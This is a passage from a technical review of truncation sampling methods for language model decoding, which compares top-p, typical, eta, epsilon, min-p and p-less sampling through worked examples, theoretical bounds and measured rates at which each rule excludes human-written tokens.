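Typical sampling must keep the top token wherever the entropy is below −ln(1 − τ), which helps explain why it resembled top-p at low entropy. The best τ for GPT-2 XL was 0.92, which puts this limit at about 2.5 nats.

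The analysis averages over contexts of similar entropy, so it could miss cases like HEAVY-TAILED. That distribution and the uniform one over 54 tokens would fall in the same entropy range. Eta sampling would keep all 3.99 nats of the uniform distribution's entropy and none of HEAVY-TAILED's, so the average of about 2 nats would be far from both values. Retained entropy also doesn't measure quality, since keeping nonsense tokens raises it.

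Hewitt and colleagues' examples of "My name", "Donald" and the list of capitals come from a second test, which used six prompts for GPT-2 Large. For each rule, they used the setting with the best MAUVE score: p = 0.95 for top-p, 0.0003 for epsilon sampling and 0.0006 for eta sampling.

| Prompt | Top-p | Epsilon | Eta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My name" | only *is* | several tokens | several tokens |
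| "Donald" | only *Trump* | several tokens | several tokens |
| "The feeling!", repeated | only the repetition | also other tokens | also other tokens |
| A list of countries and capitals | only the correct capital | also other tokens | also other tokens |
| "The" | a wide range | a restricted range | a wide range |
| "My name is" | a wide range | a restricted range | a wide range |

Epsilon sampling kept fewer words than eta sampling after "The" and "My name is", even though its probability floor was half of eta's starting floor. At these settings, eta's floor is lower than epsilon's in any distribution with more than about 82 effective candidates.

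The test left out typical sampling, but the token probabilities determine what it would have kept after "My name". With *is* at 0.96 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the entropy was at most 0.60 nats. The surprisal of *is* was therefore within 0.56 nats of the entropy, while that of every other token was at least 2.6 nats away. At the best τ for this model, 0.92, typical sampling would have kept only *is*, as top-p did. The same reasoning applies to *Trump* after "Donald".

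Eta sampling kept more than one token for each of the six prompts. None of the prompts leads to a distribution where one token has about half the probability and thousands of unlikely tokens share the rest, so they don't test how eta sampling behaves on a distribution like HEAVY-TAILED.

### Min-p

Min-p sampling resembles eta sampling but derives its floor from the top token's probability instead of exp(−h). Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define the kept set as

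A = {x : q(x) ≥ b × q(top)},

where b is a fraction between 0 and 1. They recommend values from 0.05 to 0.1. The top token always qualifies, so the rule needs no fallback. They note that contrastive decoding, a method that compares the predictions of a stronger and a weaker model, had already used a similar threshold as one of its parts.

With b = 0.1, min-p keeps one token of PEAKED, nine of STEPPED, all of UNIFORM and one of HEAVY-TAILED. The ninth token of STEPPED is exactly at the cutoff, because its probability of 0.04 is a tenth of the top token's.

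Eta sampling and min-p differ on PEAKED because eta sampling caps its floor at a constant, ε, and min-p has no cap. Eta sampling's entropy term alone, 0.03 × 0.803, would give a floor of 0.024 and remove every token but the first. The cap lowers the floor to 0.0009, which keeps the other five tokens. Min-p's floor is 0.096.

Min-p can therefore cut fairly probable tokens. A token it cuts has less than b times the top token's probability, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the cut token's probability is below b/(1 + b). With b = 0.1, this limit is about 0.09, compared with 0.05 for top-p at 0.95 and 0.0009 for eta sampling at the setting used here. By Hewitt and colleagues' absolute principle, min-p at this setting does worse than the top-p setting they criticised.

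In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model assigned these probabilities to the word after "The battle that ensued": *was* 70.3%, *lasted* 9.5%, *between* 6.2%, *left* 4.5%, *would* 3.2% and *seemed* 0.5%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first four. Min-p with b = 0.1 has a floor of 7.0% and keeps only *was* and *lasted*. Eta sampling with ε = 0.0009 keeps all six and possibly others.

Nguyen and colleagues use this prompt at a temperature of 3, where the distribution is much flatter, and present it as an example of min-p increasing diversity. But in their reported figures, min-p still kept fewer tokens than top-p. *Was* had a probability of 11.9% before truncation, 13.1% after top-p and 18.5% after min-p, so top-p kept about 0.91 of the probability mass and min-p kept about 0.64. Since both rules keep the most probable tokens first, the smaller mass means fewer tokens.

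The min-p paper's other example supports the claim that min-p is stricter when the model is confident. The prompt defines a rainbow and stops just before the word *light*. At a temperature of 3, *light* had a probability of 34.4%, *sunlight* 8.1% and *water* 3.4%. Min-p kept *light* and *sunlight*, while top-p also kept *water*, *sunshine*, *a* and *moisture*. With b = 0.1 the floor is 3.44%, so min-p only just excluded *water*, and with b = 0.05 it would have kept it.

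### P-less sampling

P-less sampling has no parameter to set. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, use the sum of the squared probabilities as the floor:

A = {x : q(x) ≥ Σ q(y)²}, with the sum running over every token y in the vocabulary.

Tan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) interpret the sum Σ q(y)² as the probability that a randomly sampled token is correct, assuming the correct token and the sampled token are independent draws from the model's distribution. The rule keeps only tokens whose probability is at least this sum.

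The sum is also the average probability of a token drawn from the model, so p-less sampling removes every token that is less probable than the average draw. This does not show that the removed tokens are wrong. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so the top token always stays. Eta sampling also always keeps the top token as long as α is below 1, although Tan and colleagues list it among the rules that need a fallback and present keeping the top token as an advantage of p-less sampling over it.

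In practice the floor is high. On STEPPED it is 0.201, so the rule keeps only the top token and discards 60% of the probability. In the toy case it is 0.33, and *the* falls just below it. With only two candidates, the rule keeps both only if their probabilities are equal. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads gives a floor of 0.52, so p-less sampling would always produce heads.

P-less sampling keeps all of UNIFORM, but a small change to the distribution can make it keep only one token. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and another's falls to zero. The floor becomes 0.00010002, slightly above the 0.0001 of each of the other 9,998 tokens, so p-less sampling removes them all. It then always produces the one remaining token, although the model gave it a probability of only 0.0002. Top-p at 0.95 would still keep 9,499 tokens, and min-p and eta sampling would keep all 9,999.

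Tan and colleagues also define a more permissive variant, p-less-norm, which subtracts (1 − Σ q(y)²)/(|V| − 1) from the floor. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the adjustment is at most 0.000008. This is too small to change which tokens are kept on STEPPED, but it lowers the floor in the altered UNIFORM example to 0.000092, so all 9,999 tokens stay.

P-less sampling keeps only the top token on three of the four test distributions, but it can keep many tokens when several have similar probabilities. Tan and colleagues report that it did significantly better than greedy decoding at creative writing, and conclude that it does more than pick the top token. Still, its floor is higher than that of min-p with b = 0.1 whenever the top token's probability is above 0.1, because the sum of squared probabilities is at least q(top)².

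### Floors built from Rényi entropies

The floors of eta, p-less and min-p sampling all come from the same family of entropies. The Rényi entropy of order k is

H_k = ln(Σ q(x)^k) / (1 − k).

The Rényi entropy of order k approaches the Shannon entropy h as k approaches 1. At k = 2 it is the collision entropy, −ln Σ q(x)², and as k goes to infinity it approaches the min-entropy, −ln q(top). *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) explains that the order controls how strongly the entropy emphasises high-probability outcomes.

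Tan and colleagues point out that the p-less floor is exp(−H₂) and propose exp(−H_k) as a general floor. Eta sampling and min-p fit the same pattern if the floor can be a fraction of this quantity. Eta's entropy term is √ε times exp(−H₁), and min-p's floor is b times exp(−H_∞). Since H_k never rises as k increases, the three quantities always stand in the same order:

exp(−h) ≤ Σ q(x)² ≤ q(top).

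| Distribution | exp(−h) | Σ q(x)² | q(top) | Eta keeps (ε = 0.0009) | P-less keeps | Min-p keeps (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 0.803 | 0.922 | 0.96 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| STEPPED | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.40 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| UNIFORM | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| HEAVY-TAILED | 0.0185 | 0.360 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At these settings, eta sampling keeps every token that p-less sampling or min-p keeps, on any distribution. This is because its floor is at most 0.03 exp(−h), while the floor is at least exp(−h) for p-less sampling and at least 0.1 exp(−h) for min-p.

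Most of the difference on STEPPED comes from the fraction rather than the order of the entropy. With a fraction of 0.1 for all three, and without eta's constant ε, the floors would be 0.013, 0.020 and 0.040, and the rules would keep 11, 10 and 9 tokens. With a fraction of 1, each would keep only the top token. P-less sampling has no parameter for adjusting the fraction, and it is strict mainly because the fraction is fixed at 1, which makes its floor exp(−H₂) itself.

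The order matters more for how a floor responds to the tail. On HEAVY-TAILED, the weak tokens account for 3.68 of the 3.99 nats of Shannon entropy, but for only about 0.01% of the sum of squared probabilities, and they have no effect on the top token's probability. If each weak token were split into ten equal parts, exp(−h) would fall by a factor of 2.5, while the floor of p-less sampling would hardly change and that of min-p would stay the same. A longer tail therefore makes eta sampling more lenient.

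## What can be proved about cutting the tail

How far truncation moves the model's distribution depends only on the kept mass, Z. By two standard measures, the change is:

- total variation distance: 1 − Z
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: −ln Z

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Truncation takes a total probability of 1 − Z from the removed tokens, and renormalisation adds the same amount to the kept ones. The absolute differences therefore sum to 2(1 − Z), so the distance is 1 − Z. *EntmaxKV* (2026) gives the same proof for truncated and renormalised attention weights. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) proves that a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also depends only on the kept mass.

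The proof that dividing by Z minimises the KL divergence is short. For any distribution r confined to the kept set A,

Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/q(x)) = Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/q_A(x)) − ln Z,

because q(x) = Z × q_A(x) for every kept token. The sum on the right is the KL divergence of r from q_A, which is zero if r equals q_A and positive otherwise.

Different ways to renormalise can give the same total variation distance from the model. Suppose a rule keeps *all* and *the* in the toy case, with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33, leaving 0.23 missing. Dividing by Z gives 0.57 and 0.43. Noarov and colleagues describe other options, including adding the missing probability in equal parts, which gives 0.555 and 0.445, and adding all of it to the top token, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. All three results are at a total variation distance of 0.23 from the model, but their KL divergences are 0.261, 0.262 and 0.282 nats.

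### What each rule spends

Top-p keeps the fewest tokens for which the KL cost is at most −ln p, or 0.051 nats at p = 0.95. Locally typical sampling has the same kind of limit, −ln τ, but does not always use the fewest tokens to meet it. At τ = 0.2 its limit is 1.61 nats. These are the costs in nats at the settings used earlier:

| Distribution | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Typical, τ = 0.2 | Eta, ε = 0.0009 |
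|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0 |
| STEPPED | 0.030 | 1.309 | 0 |
| UNIFORM | 0.051 | 1.609 | 0 |
| HEAVY-TAILED | 0.051 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Eta sampling has no such limit because it guarantees no minimum kept mass. If one token has probability a and the rest is split equally among enough other tokens, the rule keeps only the first token. The KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the original is then −ln a, which grows without bound as a approaches 0.

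KL divergence from the untruncated model adds up over a text, and for top-p with p = 0.95 it can reach up to 10.3 nats over 200 tokens. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, but if the kept mass were 0.95 at every step, the distance between the distributions of truncated and untruncated 200-token texts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.99996.

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extends the first identity to pairs of rules. If each rule keeps some number of the most probable tokens, one kept set contains the other, and the total variation distance between the two truncated distributions is one minus the smaller kept mass divided by the larger. For top-p and eta sampling on HEAVY-TAILED, this is 1 − 0.60/0.95, or 0.37. The formula does not cover typical sampling, which can drop the most probable token and did so at 8.8% of the paper's logged steps with τ = 0.2.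 On STEPPED, typical sampling at τ = 0.2 and top-p at p = 0.2 have no token in common, so their distance is 1, but the formula would give 0.33 from their kept masses of 0.27 and 0.40.

The distance between two nested rules is also the smallest possible chance that they produce different tokens when run together. Drawing a token from the wider set and using it for both rules whenever the narrower set contains it achieves this minimum. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p at b = 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 together in this way, using Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. The two texts diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of cases and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%, close to the predicted 72.2% and 94.5%.

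Two rules can be a large distance apart and still differ little in quality. The chance of divergence limits how much their accuracy can differ, but in the eight pairs where Khanbayov and Kurban measured both, the accuracy gap was at most 2.4% of that limit.

The identities show how much is lost by cutting the tail, but they give no reason to cut it. By every measure above, keeping the whole vocabulary is best. A case for truncation needs a further premise, either about the model's errors or about why a small set is desirable.

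### A guarantee for tokens above a floor

Finlayson and colleagues start from the model's errors. Their paper, published at ICLR in 2024, assumes that the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ. With q\*(x) for a token's true probability, this means

q(x) ≥ q\*(x) exp(−δ) for every token x.

Theorem 1 states that the model then overestimates no token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Whatever the model adds to one token, it must take from the others:

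q(x) − q\*(x) = Σ (q\*(y) − q(y)), with the sum running over every other token y.

By the assumption, each term is at most (1 − exp(−δ)) q\*(y). The other tokens' true probabilities sum to at most 1, so the total is at most 1 − exp(−δ).

Corollary 1 applies this to truncation. If a token's true probability is zero, all the probability the model gives it is overestimation, so that probability cannot exceed 1 − exp(−δ). A rule that keeps only tokens above this bound therefore never produces a token whose true probability is zero.

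The corollary does not limit how many tokens with non-zero true probability a rule discards, so it gives no reason to prefer a moderate floor to a severe one.

### How accurate the model would have to be

For a small δ, the floor is almost equal to δ, so a low floor requires a very accurate model:

| Largest underestimate, δ | Lowest ratio of model to true probability | Floor required |
|---|---|---|
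| 0.0009 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Eta sampling with ε = 0.0009 never has a floor above 0.0009, so the theorem covers it only if the model's probability for every token is at least 99.91% of the true one. If the model underestimates even one token's probability by 10%, the required floor is about 0.1, which would keep only the top token of STEPPED. If the model halves one token's probability, the required floor is 0.5, and at most one token can exceed it.

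No real model is likely to be accurate to within 0.1% on every token. Finlayson and colleagues derive only one value of δ without an assumption, the surprisal of the model's least probable token, which works because a true log-probability cannot exceed zero. For a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, that surprisal is 10.8 nats, and the floor is 0.99998.

The floor is so high because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability lands on a single wrong token. That case can occur, so nobody can lower the bound without assuming more, as the smoothing model behind eta sampling does. If the noise in that model has a weight of 0.2, the language model's probabilities are at least 80% of the true ones, so δ is at most 0.223 and Theorem 1 requires a floor of 0.2. If the noise is also nearly uniform over 50,000 tokens, a floor of 0.000006 is enough. The protection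 at low floors therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are spread out.

For top-p, the largest δ that the theorem covers changes from step to step. With the implicit thresholds at p = 0.95, the guarantee holds for δ up to 3.2 on PEAKED but only up to 0.0001 on HEAVY-TAILED. Finlayson and colleagues interpret rules with a changing threshold as heuristics for guessing where the model's errors are smaller. Under that interpretation, using top-p means assuming that the model is far more accurate on HEAVY-TAILED than on PEAKED, based only on the shape of the distribution.

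The corollary does not justify dropping the top token, as typical sampling can do. Whether a kept set is safe depends on its least probable token, and the top token is always the easiest to certify.

### The softmax bottleneck

Finlayson and colleagues show that a sampler can in principle keep a good token while removing a more probable bad one, which no probability floor can do. This holds if the model's errors come from the softmax bottleneck, a limit in the model's design.

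Before the softmax, the model summarises the context as a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score per token. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the model cannot set all the scores independently. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with one row per context, has a rank of at most d + 1, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 patterns. If the same table for real language has a higher rank, the model must get some probabilities wrong however long it trains.

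According to *Lost in Backpropagation*, the bottleneck does not restrict which top-token probabilities a model can reach, so greedy decoding is in theory unaffected. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that the bottleneck partly restricts what models can express in practice.

Finlayson and colleagues also use the bottleneck to argue that δ is limited, since the model's table should reasonably approximate the true one. But the theorem they cite gives the smallest possible squared error over the whole table, which does not limit the error on any one token. The theorem also requires finite entries, while a token with zero true probability has a log-probability of minus infinity. In *Decoding Game*, Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024) object that overestimation has broader causes than the bottleneck, and that the theory does not explain why one should rescale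 all the remaining probabilities by the same factor.

### Basis-aware sampling

The bottleneck leaves a trace that a sampler can use. Training minimises the expected surprisal of the true next token. If h is the best possible choice for a context, a small change to it cannot lower this loss, so the derivative with respect to h is zero. Working out the derivative gives

Wᵀq = Wᵀq\*.

The model's distribution and the true one thus agree on d weighted sums, even if they disagree on individual tokens. This implies Theorem 2, which states that if every distribution that matches these sums gives token x a non-zero probability, then the true distribution does too.

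Basis-aware threshold sampling combines this test with the earlier assumption. It draws a token x from the model's distribution q and searches for a distribution r with r(x) = 0, Wᵀr = Wᵀq and r(y) ≤ q(y) exp(δ) for every token y. If such an r exists, the true probability of x might be zero, so the method rejects x and draws again.

A toy example from the paper has three tokens and d = 1. The weights in W are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and no true probability may exceed 1.9 times the model's.

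- **Token 1 (0.33):** the distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) satisfies every condition, so the method rejects the token.
- **Token 2 (0.50):** without it, the weighted sum cannot exceed 0.55, but the model's is 0.586. The method keeps the token.
- **Token 3 (0.17):** without it, matching the sum would require a probability of about 0.78 for token 1, whose limit is 0.63. The method keeps the token.

The corresponding floor is 1 − 1/1.9, or 0.47, which would keep only token 2. The basis-aware test also keeps the least probable token but rejects one that is almost twice as likely.

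GPT-2 XL shows the same pattern after the word "Taylor". *Swift* has a probability of 0.43, and the fragment *Sw* has 0.0022, probably because its row in W resembles that of *Swift*. Eta sampling kept *Sw* and cut *Hicks* (0.0017) and *Wood* (0.0016), while the basis-aware version cut *Sw* and kept the other two. The basis-aware version also made a less sensible choice, cutting *Martin* but keeping *Kits*, although both had a probability of 0.0011.

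A non-zero true probability is also a low standard. After a list of capitals ending with "The capital of Ghana is", the basis-aware method kept *Kum*, presumably the start of Kumasi, as well as the start of Accra. Someone on the internet has surely mistaken Kumasi for the capital, so *Kum* has a non-zero probability in internet text, and the method is right to keep it by its own criterion.

### The pilot results

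Finlayson and colleagues tested the basis-aware method on four sizes of GPT-2, using 5,000 prompts from a collection of web text. They matched each basis-aware setting to an eta setting that rejected the same share of human-written tokens. When each rule used its best setting, no method was consistently best. At stricter settings, closer to greedy decoding, the basis-aware version scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher on MAUVE, out of 100, at all four sizes. Human raters preferred it to ordinary eta sampling by 43% to 38% in one comparison and by 48% to 47% in a stricter one.

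In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, the method did no better than top-p on the four GPT-2 models but beat it on Llama-2-7B, with a MAUVE score of 0.890 against 0.853. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

The strongest evidence that the bottleneck matters is that GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score rose when r had to match more weighted sums, even after Finlayson and colleagues adjusted for how much human text the method rejected.

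The full search took over a minute per token. Replacing W's hundreds of columns with about 20 combinations of them cut this to about a second. The average was 0.1 seconds per token, because most draws are probable enough to accept without a search. The replacement also leaves fewer conditions on r, so the method rejects at least as many tokens as before. For some prompts, a strict epsilon version accepted no tokens.

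Theorem 2 also assumes that h is optimal for every context, whereas a real model computes h with parameters shared across all contexts. *Lost in Backpropagation* gives another reason to doubt this assumption: W also discards much of the training signal during backpropagation. The equation can therefore hold only approximately, and the pilot does not show how much error the test can tolerate.

### Putting a price on each token

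Other researchers leave the true distribution aside and treat decoding as an optimisation problem. Noarov and colleagues look for the distribution r that minimises

divergence from the model + λ × number of tokens with non-zero probability,

where λ is the price of a token. For a wide class of divergences, they prove that the best set always consists of the most probable tokens. They also prove that the cost is convex in the number of tokens, so a search can stop as soon as adding another token raises the cost.

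With KL divergence, the total penalty for keeping the top k tokens is −ln Z + λk, where Z is their combined probability. Adding the next token lowers the penalty if its probability exceeds (exp(λ) − 1)Z. With λ = 0.01 nats, the rule keeps 3 tokens of PEAKED, all 12 of STEPPED, 100 of UNIFORM and one of HEAVY-TAILED. This is top-k sampling with a k that adapts to the distribution, up to a maximum of about 1/λ.

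No fixed penalty per token reproduces top-p. At p = 0.95, top-p keeps one token of PEAKED, which requires a penalty of at least 0.0206 nats, and 3,501 tokens of HEAVY-TAILED, which requires a penalty of about 0.0001 nats. Top-p does solve a related problem by keeping the fewest tokens for which the KL divergence is at most −ln p. But that limit is p in another form, so this doesn't explain why the limit should be the same at every step or what it should be.

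Replacing KL divergence with total variation in the objective, a change not taken from the paper, gives epsilon sampling. The quantity to minimize is then 1 − Z plus λ for each token kept. Removing a token increases the first term by the token's probability and reduces the second by λ, so the best set contains exactly the tokens with probabilities above λ (or the top token, if none qualifies). Setting λ to eta sampling's floor, min(ε, √ε exp(−h)), gives eta sampling. The objective gives no reason for λ to be lower when entropy is high, so eta sampling still depends on the smoothing model for that.

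### The nucleus as a constraint

Ji and colleagues use a different objective, which rewards a high expected score and penalises some property of r. The negative-entropy penalty that yields softmax never truncates, because the marginal benefit of raising a token's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

To obtain top-p, Ji and colleagues therefore build the nucleus by the usual sorting procedure and require r to be zero outside it. The optimisation then determines the probabilities inside the nucleus, but not which tokens belong to it. The same is true of their version of top-k.

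The framework yields a kept set if the penalty is quadratic instead. The solution, sparsemax, subtracts a common amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. For the toy scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, with a penalty weight of 1, that amount is 0.55. Subtracting it leaves *all* with probability 0.65 and *the* with 0.35, and removes the other two words. The quadratic penalty therefore gives a rule that cuts words, but that rule is not top-p, typical or eta sampling.

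*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, a follow-up by Ji, Khamis and colleagues (September 2026), includes typical and eta sampling alongside top-p. It uses all three as rules for choosing the candidate tokens before the optimisation begins. The framework accepts any candidate set, so their inclusion is not evidence for any of them.

### A cut derived from a worst case

In 2024, Chen and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to design an objective for which a known rule is optimal, and that doing so explains little. They instead derive the cut from uncertainty about the model. They assume that the true distribution may lie anywhere within a total variation distance c of the model's, and the decoder maximises the expected log-probability of its token under the worst such distribution.

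Any token with a probability of c or less must go, because its true probability could be zero, which would make the expected log-probability minus infinity. Among the rest, the solution works down the list from the most probable token and keeps token x as long as

Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/q(x)) ≤ c, with the sum running over the tokens ahead of x.

To a first approximation, the best probabilities for the kept tokens are the model's own probabilities divided by Z, their sum. Chen and colleagues show that, apart from constants, the logarithm is the only objective with this property.

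The derived rule differs from top-p and can reproduce it only if c is chosen anew at every step, much as Noarov and colleagues' objective would need a new penalty. The rule is also very strict. In the toy case, it keeps *the* only if c is at least 0.127, and with c = 0.05 it keeps only the top token on PEAKED, STEPPED and HEAVY-TAILED. The theorem requires c to be below the top token's probability, but the experiments relaxed this condition and used values of 0.95 and 0.99, so their good MAUVE scores do not test the theorem.

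Typical sampling is harder to derive than nucleus or eta sampling. Noarov and colleagues' solution and the worst-case solution always keep the most probable token, but typical sampling can drop it. Meister and colleagues' procedure for typical sampling does not always keep the set of tokens that optimizes even their own objective.

An objective can also depart from the order of probability because it accounts for how similar tokens are. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a cut by how far the removed probability must move to reach the kept tokens, using distances between the model's internal representations of the tokens. This quantity equals (1 − Z) times the distance between the removed and kept parts of the distribution. If all tokens are equally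 far apart, it reduces to the total variation distance, 1 − Z. Otherwise, removing a token has less effect when a similar token remains, so two distributions with identical probabilities can have different kept sets.

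## How often each rule excludes the word a person wrote

Human writing can be used to check truncation rules without any theory of the model's errors. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran open models over human-written text and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the set that a truncation rule kept. In those cases, a model using the rule could not have produced the writer's token at that point, even though it gave the token some probability.

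### The exclusion rate

For a human text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, the exclusion rate is

(number of positions t at which x_t is not in A_t) / T,

where A_t is the kept set that the rule selects from the model's distribution after the writer's own preceding words. In the toy case, top-p at 0.9 keeps *all*, *the* and *your*, so a writer who continued with *that* would add one exclusion.

The five models were GPT-2 XL and four with 7 to 11 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Falcon2-11B. The 5,261 texts comprised 1,947 samples of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 Wikinews reports. These are the averages over models and genres, from the lowest exclusion rate to the highest:

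| Rule and setting | Average tokens kept | Average kept mass | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 91 | 0.96 | 4.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 0.96 | 4.7% |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 212 | 0.96 | 4.7% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 89 | 0.95 | 5.3% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 44 | 0.94 | 6.7% |
| Eta, ε = 0.002 | 66 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 0.92 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 0.92 | 8.8% |
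| Typical, τ = 0.9 | 91 | 0.92 | 8.8% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 0.82 | 18.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 7 | 0.72 | 29.6% |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 8 | 0.46 | 54.9% |

Four of these settings keep about 90 tokens on average, but top-p and typical sampling at 0.9 exclude roughly twice as many human-written tokens as epsilon sampling at 0.0003. Eta sampling at 0.0009 excludes a number in between.

Vocabularies differ between models, so set sizes are strictly comparable only within one model. The advantage of probability floors also holds within each model. For every model, both epsilon and eta sampling had a setting that excluded fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping fewer tokens on average. With Falcon2-11B, for example, epsilon sampling excluded 6.2% of human tokens and kept an average of 39 tokens, while top-p excluded 10.1% and kept 53.

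Garcés Arias and colleagues did not test min-p. However, eta sampling with ε = 0.0009 keeps every token that min-p keeps with b = 0.1, so min-p with b = 0.1 would exclude at least 5.3% of the same human-written tokens.

### Exclusion follows the discarded probability

If a writer's token were a random draw from the model's distribution, the rule would exclude it with probability 1 − Z, the probability that the rule discards. The average exclusion rate over a text would then equal the average of 1 − Z. A model for which these two averages are equal is calibrated, at least for this purpose.

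The rates in the table are close to that prediction. In all twelve rows, the exclusion rate exceeds the discarded probability by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. Rounding could explain some of the individual gaps, but not why all of them are positive. Slight overconfidence would explain that, and Ravfogel and colleagues found overconfidence in the OPT models. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that agreement on average does not prove that a model is calibrated, because errors in different contexts can cancel out.

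The tie between top-p and typical sampling is therefore expected. At a setting of 0.9, both rules keep 0.92 of the probability on average, so with a calibrated model they would exclude the person's word equally often, whichever tokens they kept. They do mostly keep the same tokens at this setting, since typical sampling must keep the top token wherever the entropy is below 2.3 nats.

The differences between genres fit this account. In a separate analysis of the same texts, top-k with k = 10 excluded 15.7% of tokens in news, 18.1% in fiction and 20.4% in Wikipedia articles. With top-p at 0.9, the rates were much closer, at 8.7% in news, 7.4% in fiction and 7.9% in Wikipedia articles. Top-k discards more probability where the model spreads it over more tokens, while top-p at 0.9 never discards more than 10% at any position. The slightly higher top-p rate for news may mean that the models were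 more overconfident there. The models' training data probably included the fiction and Wikipedia collections, which could have made those texts easier to predict.

That overlap with the training data may also make these rates too low for new text. Only one passage, a Wikinews article from January 2026, is later than the training of all the models. With k = 10, GPT-2 XL's kept sets missed 24.6% of the passage's tokens and Qwen2-7B's missed 14.8%, compared with the five-model news average of 15.7%. There is no dramatic increase in this passage, but a single passage cannot settle the question.

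### Typical sampling at a low setting

At τ = 0.2, typical sampling excluded 54.9% of human tokens, although it kept eight tokens on average. Greedy decoding, which keeps only the model's first choice, excluded fewer, at 49.5% in the separate analysis.

Typical sampling can exclude the writer's word more often than greedy decoding does only if it often drops the most probable token. Whenever it keeps that token, it keeps everything greedy decoding would. The gap is about five percentage points, so in at least about one position in twenty, the writer used the most probable token and typical sampling removed it.

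Garcés Arias and colleagues attribute the high rate to the surprising words people use, which typical sampling treats as atypical. The comparison with greedy decoding shows that some of the excluded words are predictable ones. Meister and colleagues argued in 2022 that human words have a surprisal close to the entropy, but the setting they preferred for stories excludes more than half of the words people wrote in these texts.

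### Why a constant floor does best on this measure

Garcés Arias and colleagues attribute the advantage of epsilon and eta sampling to having no cap on rank or total probability, which lets both rules keep more tokens where the distribution is flat. This explains why they do better than top-p, but not why epsilon sampling, whose probability floor never falls, does better than eta sampling. The derivation below, which is not in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, explains both results.

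Recall that at any one position, a floor of λ minimises the discarded probability plus a price of λ for each token kept. Since this is true at every position, the same floor everywhere also maximises

average kept mass − λ × average number of tokens kept.

Any other rule that keeps the same number of tokens on average must then keep at most the same average probability mass. If the model is calibrated, that rule cannot exclude fewer of the tokens people wrote.

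The theorem is known from work on classifiers that return several candidate labels instead of one. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) proves a version that allows for ties, where the best rule may keep only some of the labels exactly at the threshold.

An example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose half the positions in a text have the distribution STEPPED and half have UNIFORM. Top-p at 0.9 keeps 8 tokens of STEPPED and 9,000 of UNIFORM, and discards 10% of the probability in each. Keeping four fewer tokens of UNIFORM and the four missing tokens of STEPPED leaves the average number of tokens unchanged. The discarded probability rises to 10.04% in UNIFORM but falls to zero in STEPPED, so the average falls from 10% to about 5%.

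Top-p cannot make this exchange because it must reach its target probability mass at every position, however many tokens that takes. This also explains why top-k with k = 50 excludes fewer human tokens (8.1%) than top-p at 0.9, even though top-p keeps 86 tokens on average and adapts to the distribution. Much of top-p's average comes from very large sets in flat contexts, where each extra token adds little probability.

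Eta sampling has a milder form of the same handicap, because it lowers its probability threshold in flat contexts to keep words that epsilon sampling would cut. An average over all positions hides the loss of those words, because keeping them would require allowing a great many tokens and excluding them is therefore efficient on this measure.

Comparing the two epsilon settings also gives a rough check of whether the models assign accurate probabilities to unlikely tokens. Lowering the floor from 0.0009 to 0.0003 adds 47 tokens on average, each with a probability between those two values. If the probabilities are accurate, the added tokens should include the one a person wrote between 1.4% and 4.2% of the time. They include it 2.5% of the time, so people seem to use these tokens about as often as the models predict, at least after a human-written context.

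Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, survey the problems that such rules solve:

| Aim | Limit | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | Number of candidates at each position | Top-k |
| Fewest candidates | Chance of error at each position | Top-p |
| Fewest errors | Average number of candidates | Constant floor |
| Fewest candidates | Average error rate | Constant floor |

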